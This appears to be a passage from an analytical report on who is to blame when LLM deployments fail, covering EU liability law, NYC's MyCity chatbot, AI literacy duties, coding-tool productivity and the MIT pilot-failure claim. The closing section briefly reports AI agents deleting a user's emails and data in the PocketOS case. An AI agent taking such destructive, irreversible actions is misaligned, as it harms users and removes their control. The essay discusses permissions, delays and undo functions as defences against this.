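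A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the directive's introductory text, this includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's loss of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. A maker would therefore have trouble defending a medical app that is safe only when patients describe their symptoms as a doctor would. But if the injured person was also at fault, a court can reduce the compensation or refuse it.

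The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use for professional purposes. It would not cover many of the losses described so far, including purely financial ones like Moffatt's fare and the loss of business data like Crane's.

It is unclear whether the directive covers a chatbot's bad advice, because it treats software as a product but not information. Under the old rules, the EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's maker could argue that a wrong answer is also only information. An injured user could reply that the software was defective because it generated the answer.

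## What attribution means for deployment decisions

Courts decide who pays for a failure, but a company or public body that uses an LLM also has to decide what to change. The right change depends on what caused the failure.

| Diagnosis | Usual remedy | Cost if the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user lacked skill | Train users, or restrict the tool to experienced ones | Trained users meet the same errors, and excluded users lose a tool that could have helped them |
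| The model wasn't good enough | Wait, or switch to a better model | The firm gives up a useful tool, or pays for a new model and gets the same failures |
| The product was badly designed | Change the interface, permissions or checks | The tool becomes slower to use, with no fewer errors |

Comparing cases that differ in only one way can help find the cause of a failure. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) describes a law firm that spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool. One of its lawyers kept using ChatGPT for drafting because the purchased tool gave rigid summaries that she couldn't adjust, although its vendor claimed to use the same underlying technology. If the vendor was right, the firm needed a better product built around the same model, and neither training the lawyer nor waiting for a better model would have helped much.

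Other failures look like the user's fault, but the model could have prevented them. Arachne's 2026 essay *AI's Reliability Gap* describes Human-in-Loop-Bench, which gives agents software and database tasks in which a necessary fact is missing or contradictory. The agents can ask a simulated user for it. When the benchmark came out, models given complete information succeeded at least once in three attempts on 75–89% of tasks. When information was missing, they did so on only 4–24%, though the best score under that condition has since risen to about 29%. A manager who read only the requests would blame whoever wrote them, even though the agent could have asked for the missing information.

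### The same success rate can support opposite decisions

Suppose an accounting firm wants its staff to ask an LLM tax questions. All the numbers in this example are invented. A correct answer is worth 1 to the firm. An error that the user notices costs 0.2, because it wastes a few minutes, and an unnoticed error costs 5, because it reaches a client. The model answers 80% of questions correctly for both experts and novices, but experts notice most of its errors and novices don't.

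| Per 1,000 questions | Correct | Noticed errors | Unnoticed errors | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 800 | 160 | 40 | 568 |
| Novices | 800 | 30 | 170 | −56 |

The experts' gain is 800 − (160 × 0.2) − (40 × 5) = 568. The novices' gain is 800 − (30 × 0.2) − (170 × 5) = −56. The firm should give the tool to its experts but not yet to its novices.

A trial that recorded only the success rate or only the average gain would miss this difference. If each group asked half the questions, the firm would gain 256 per 1,000, and the tool would seem worth giving to everyone. The firm would lose more if it withdrew the tool from everyone after a novice sent a client a bad answer, because it would give up a gain of 568 for every 1,000 questions its experts would have asked.

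The novices are also close to breaking even. With 200 errors per 1,000 questions, the gain is 760 − 4.8*u*, where *u* is the number of unnoticed errors. The gain is positive when *u* is 158 or less, so the novices would have to notice at least 42 errors instead of 30. Any of the three remedies could achieve that.

| Change for novices | Correct | Noticed errors | Unnoticed errors | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
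| Training doubles the errors they notice | 800 | 60 | 140 | 88 |
| A better model halves the errors | 900 | 15 | 85 | 472 |
| Software flags half of the errors they miss | 800 | 115 | 85 | 352 |

The firm would have to subtract the cost of each remedy, and different assumptions would change how the remedies rank. To choose well, it needs to know how many errors each group misses and what a missed error costs. It could estimate the number of missed errors by having an expert check a random sample of the answers that staff accepted.

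A better model might help novices less than the table suggests if the errors that remain are harder to see. Arachne cites SusVibes, a set of 200 programming tasks based on real security flaws. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Fable 5, wrote working code for 72.6% of the tasks but secure code for 29%. So at least 43% of its programs worked but were insecure, and a novice who tested them only by running them would have accepted them all. Ordinary programming tasks would probably produce fewer such flaws, because the SusVibes tasks were chosen for their security risks.

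The firm might instead try to restrict novices to the questions the model gets right. On TaxBench, a test built from real clients' tax questions, Arachne reports that GPT-5.5 Pro succeeded on about 78% of single attempts, and on all five attempts for about 29% of tasks. A model with the same 78% chance on every task would also succeed on all five attempts about 29% of the time (0.78⁵ is 0.29). The failures therefore seem to be spread across nearly all the tasks, and a list of forbidden topics would do little to prevent them. Newer models may do better, but a firm can run the same test on whichever model it plans to buy.

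### New York City's chatbot, and a bank's job cuts

In autumn 2023, New York City launched a chatbot on its MyCity website to help business owners check local rules. Journalists at The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the chatbot told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips, suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, and could not correctly state the minimum wage. People asked it about the law because they didn't know it themselves, so many could not have noticed these errors.

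The city kept the chatbot online, and Mayor Eric Adams said his staff were identifying the problems and would fix them. NYU Tandon's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* reports that Julia Stoyanovich, a professor there, called the decision "reckless and irresponsible". The city's own commissioner for small businesses, Kevin Kim, had alluded to the Air Canada case in a panel discussion and then said that government couldn't lose people's trust "even one time", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024).

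The city then tried a version of each remedy. It improved some of the answers, apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would accept, and warned users not to treat its replies as legal or professional advice. Readers of The Markup kept finding wrong answers.

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it was costing about half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by February 4. Mamdani presented the shutdown as a way to help close a $12 billion budget gap, although half a million dollars is about 0.004% of that. The saving may be smaller still. The Markup couldn't establish the running costs, but noted that building the chatbot's foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000, which the city had already spent if that was the cost Mamdani was quoting.

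Withdrawing the chatbot was probably right, since business owners can look up the rules on the city's website and a wrong answer could lead them to break the law. But in giving his reasons, Mayor Mamdani didn't cite an error rate or say whether a 2026 model would have fixed the problem. A better model might not have been enough. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concludes that the city poorly managed the whole MyCity system, on which it had spent $100 million. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) shows that his decision wasn't a general rejection of AI.

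In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The Finance Sector Union objected that calls were increasing and staff were working overtime to answer them. In August the bank cancelled the cuts and admitted that its assessment had been inadequate. The dispute was about how much work remained for people, so management made the mistake even if the bot correctly answered every call it took.

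Organisations can find some of these problems before release by testing a product with the people who will use it, as Bean and colleagues recommend for medical chatbots. Google's researchers tested the health chatbot described by Sayres and colleagues this way, and found that changing the layout got people to answer the chatbot's questions. A training course on reading its replies would have been a much more expensive solution.

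### Warnings and staff training

By January 2026, visitors to the MyCity chatbot had to accept its limitations before using it. People who read a warning like this learn that some answers are wrong, but not which ones. A restaurant owner can either look up every answer, in which case the chatbot saves little time, or ignore the warning and get no protection from it. The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues suggests that hedged wording on doubtful answers is more useful. Error rates for particular subjects, which some people in the survey by Kelley and colleagues asked for, are also more useful than a general warning.

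European Union law makes employers partly responsible for their staff's lack of skill with AI. Since February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act has required organisations that provide or use AI systems to address their staff's "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. Originally, organisations had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level" of it. The amended text, which Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy* reproduces, requires only "measures to support the development of AI literacy" and doesn't oblige anyone to guarantee a particular level.

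The amendment is part of the law that also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. It took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* says national authorities would start enforcing the duty on August 3. The EU therefore weakened the duty a week before anyone could be penalised for ignoring it.

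The duty still applies to the use of ordinary chatbots, by contractors as well as employees. Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, says firms don't need certificates, standardised courses or an AI officer, but that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if someone is harmed. It advises firms to record what they do. An employer that blames an untrained clerk for an error may therefore be at fault itself. In *AI Literacy*, guidance from before the amendment, the European Commission warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient".

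It is unclear whether the training works. Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026), in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme achieves what Article 4 requires. They note that company courses mostly teach people to be productive with AI, whereas the law is about whether people understand how it fails. A productivity course at the invented accounting firm might improve the novices' questions without helping them notice more errors. Velasco and colleagues would match training to each person's role, so that everyone learns that AI can make things up, regular users learn to check its output, and people overseeing high-risk systems must demonstrate competence. They advise against certificates until researchers have a validated way to measure what people have learned.

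The few trials of prompting lessons were too small or too loosely controlled to settle whether training reduces errors at work. A firm that trains its staff should test, before and after the training, whether they can spot mistakes planted in a model's answers.

### More code, but fewer extra releases

A company that buys AI coding tools and sees little extra software may conclude that its developers are using them badly or that the tools don't work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) offer a third explanation in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*: the tools speed up only part of the job.

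The researchers combined Microsoft's usage data with public records from GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, for more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Many developers who seem not to use AI use it privately, and going back a year reduces the number of these hidden users in the comparison group. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three kinds of tool in the study: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

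| Measure of output | Multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human work, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. If the previous stage produces *A* times as much and people put in the same effort as before, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

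[*θA*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + (1 − *θ*)]<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>, where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *θ* measures how much the stage depends on the previous one, and *σ* measures how easily extra code can replace human work. The estimated *σ* is 0.25, so *ρ* is −3 and code is a poor substitute for review. If *θ* is 0.5 (an invented value), doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by just under 26%, which is the limit however much code is added. A firm in this position would gain more from faster reviews than from another improvement in writing code.

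Releases of new apps increased on the Apple and Google app stores and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four marketplaces in the study. More of the new apps failed to find even a modest audience. These apps may have been poor, or people may need longer to discover them.

This wasn't a randomised trial, and developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues found no difference in the two groups' earlier trends and, as a check, ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. They had no direct measure of software quality and no data on programs that companies write for their own use. Arachne treats the results as modest and unreliability as an important reason why AI's economic effects have been limited. Unreliable code needs more review, but so would a huge increase in good code, and the study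 can't separate the two. A 30% rise in releases is also a large gain, though it would disappoint a buyer who expected 180%.

### Did 95% of company AI pilots fail?

The most quoted evidence that companies expected too much comes from *The GenAI Divide*, published by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in July 2025. Estrada's Fortune article, *MIT report* (2025), made it famous with a headline stating that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. In the report, Challapally and colleagues made a different but no better supported claim, that 95% of organisations were "getting zero return". Their figures are percentages of all the organisations they studied.

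| | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose LLMs such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Task-specific AI tools | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% of organisations reported to have had "zero return" include the 80% that never piloted a task-specific tool. As Wiblin (2026) points out, about a quarter of those that did run a pilot succeeded (5% out of 20%). For general-purpose LLMs, the same calculation gives a success rate of 80%. That rate also makes "zero return" hard to believe, although Challapally and colleagues argue that those tools mainly help individuals and have little effect on profits.

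The estimate of a quarter is also weak. The researchers interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed projects, but Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) gives 150 interviews and 350 survey responses. Wiblin thinks the 5% comes from the interviews, which would make it two or three organisations out of about ten with pilots. If three out of ten succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be about 7% to 65%.

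Challapally and colleagues counted a task-specific tool as successful if users or executives said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. They did not check the accounts, and they acknowledge that organisations may have defined success differently. Wiblin therefore goes too far in concluding that a quarter of custom AI projects rapidly turned a profit. According to Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025), Wharton professor Kevin Werbach called on the project to release its data or retract the report.

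The report's explanation of the failures deserves as much doubt as the number. People in the study rated unwillingness to adopt new tools as the most common barrier, followed by concerns about output quality. Challapally and colleagues concluded instead that the main barrier was that AI tools don't remember feedback or adapt to a company's work. They recommended agents that do, and named NANDA's own technology as part of the solution. Wiblin notes that all four of them were developing or selling such systems. They may still be right, since the lawyer who preferred ChatGPT also complained that it kept repeating the same mistakes. But a firm that accepted their diagnosis would probably have bought new software, while one that believed the survey would have started by asking its staff why they didn't want the tools.

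Other surveys found high failure rates too. Fortune cites Capgemini's 2023 finding that 88% of AI pilots never reached production, and S&P Global's 2025 finding that companies had abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots. But companies run pilots to find out whether something works, so a company that cheaply tests ten ideas and keeps one may have judged the technology well.

### Agents for people with no training

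Companies tend to keep their agents under close supervision. Arachne cites a February 2026 study by Pan and colleagues in which 68% of agents in real use took at most ten steps before a person intervened. AI companies now sell agents to people who have no IT department to set such limits, so those who connect one to their email or bank account have to decide for themselves what it may do.

The EU's AI literacy duty won't help people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* excludes them from the definition of a "deployer", and providers have to train only their own staff and others who operate the system on their behalf. If a woman lets an agent manage her personal email, no employer has to train her, so her protection depends mostly on the product's design.

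One possible safeguard is to make the agent ask before it acts, but this works only if people read and understand the requests. Suppose an agent asks for approval 40 times a day, and one request in 1,000 would do harm. The user will see a harmful request about once every 25 days, among 999 harmless ones, and may well have stopped reading by then. Now suppose the agent asks only about deletions and large purchases, about twice a day, and these include all the harmful requests. One request in 50 will then be harmful, and the user will have a better chance of catching it, though they still have to recognise it.

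Limited permissions work even when the user isn't paying attention. An agent that can draft emails but not send them can't send an embarrassing one, and a spending limit caps the cost of a mistaken purchase. Seth's Blog's *Operator error* recommends this approach to product designers in general, arguing that it is better to have a few customers complain that a product wouldn't let them do everything than to have customers complain that it let them break it. Summer Yue blamed herself when her agent deleted her emails, contrary to the post's claim that consumers never do, but the advice doesn't depend on whom people blame.

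Strict limits can also make an agent useless for the job people bought it to do, such as clearing an inbox. Delays and undo functions avoid much of this problem. An agent could move emails to a folder and delete them a month later. Railway's website already had a similar delay before the PocketOS incident, keeping deleted data for 48 hours. The user then only has to notice that something is missing, which takes much less skill than predicting what the agent will do. The agent still needs approval before it sends emails or makes payments that can't be reversed.
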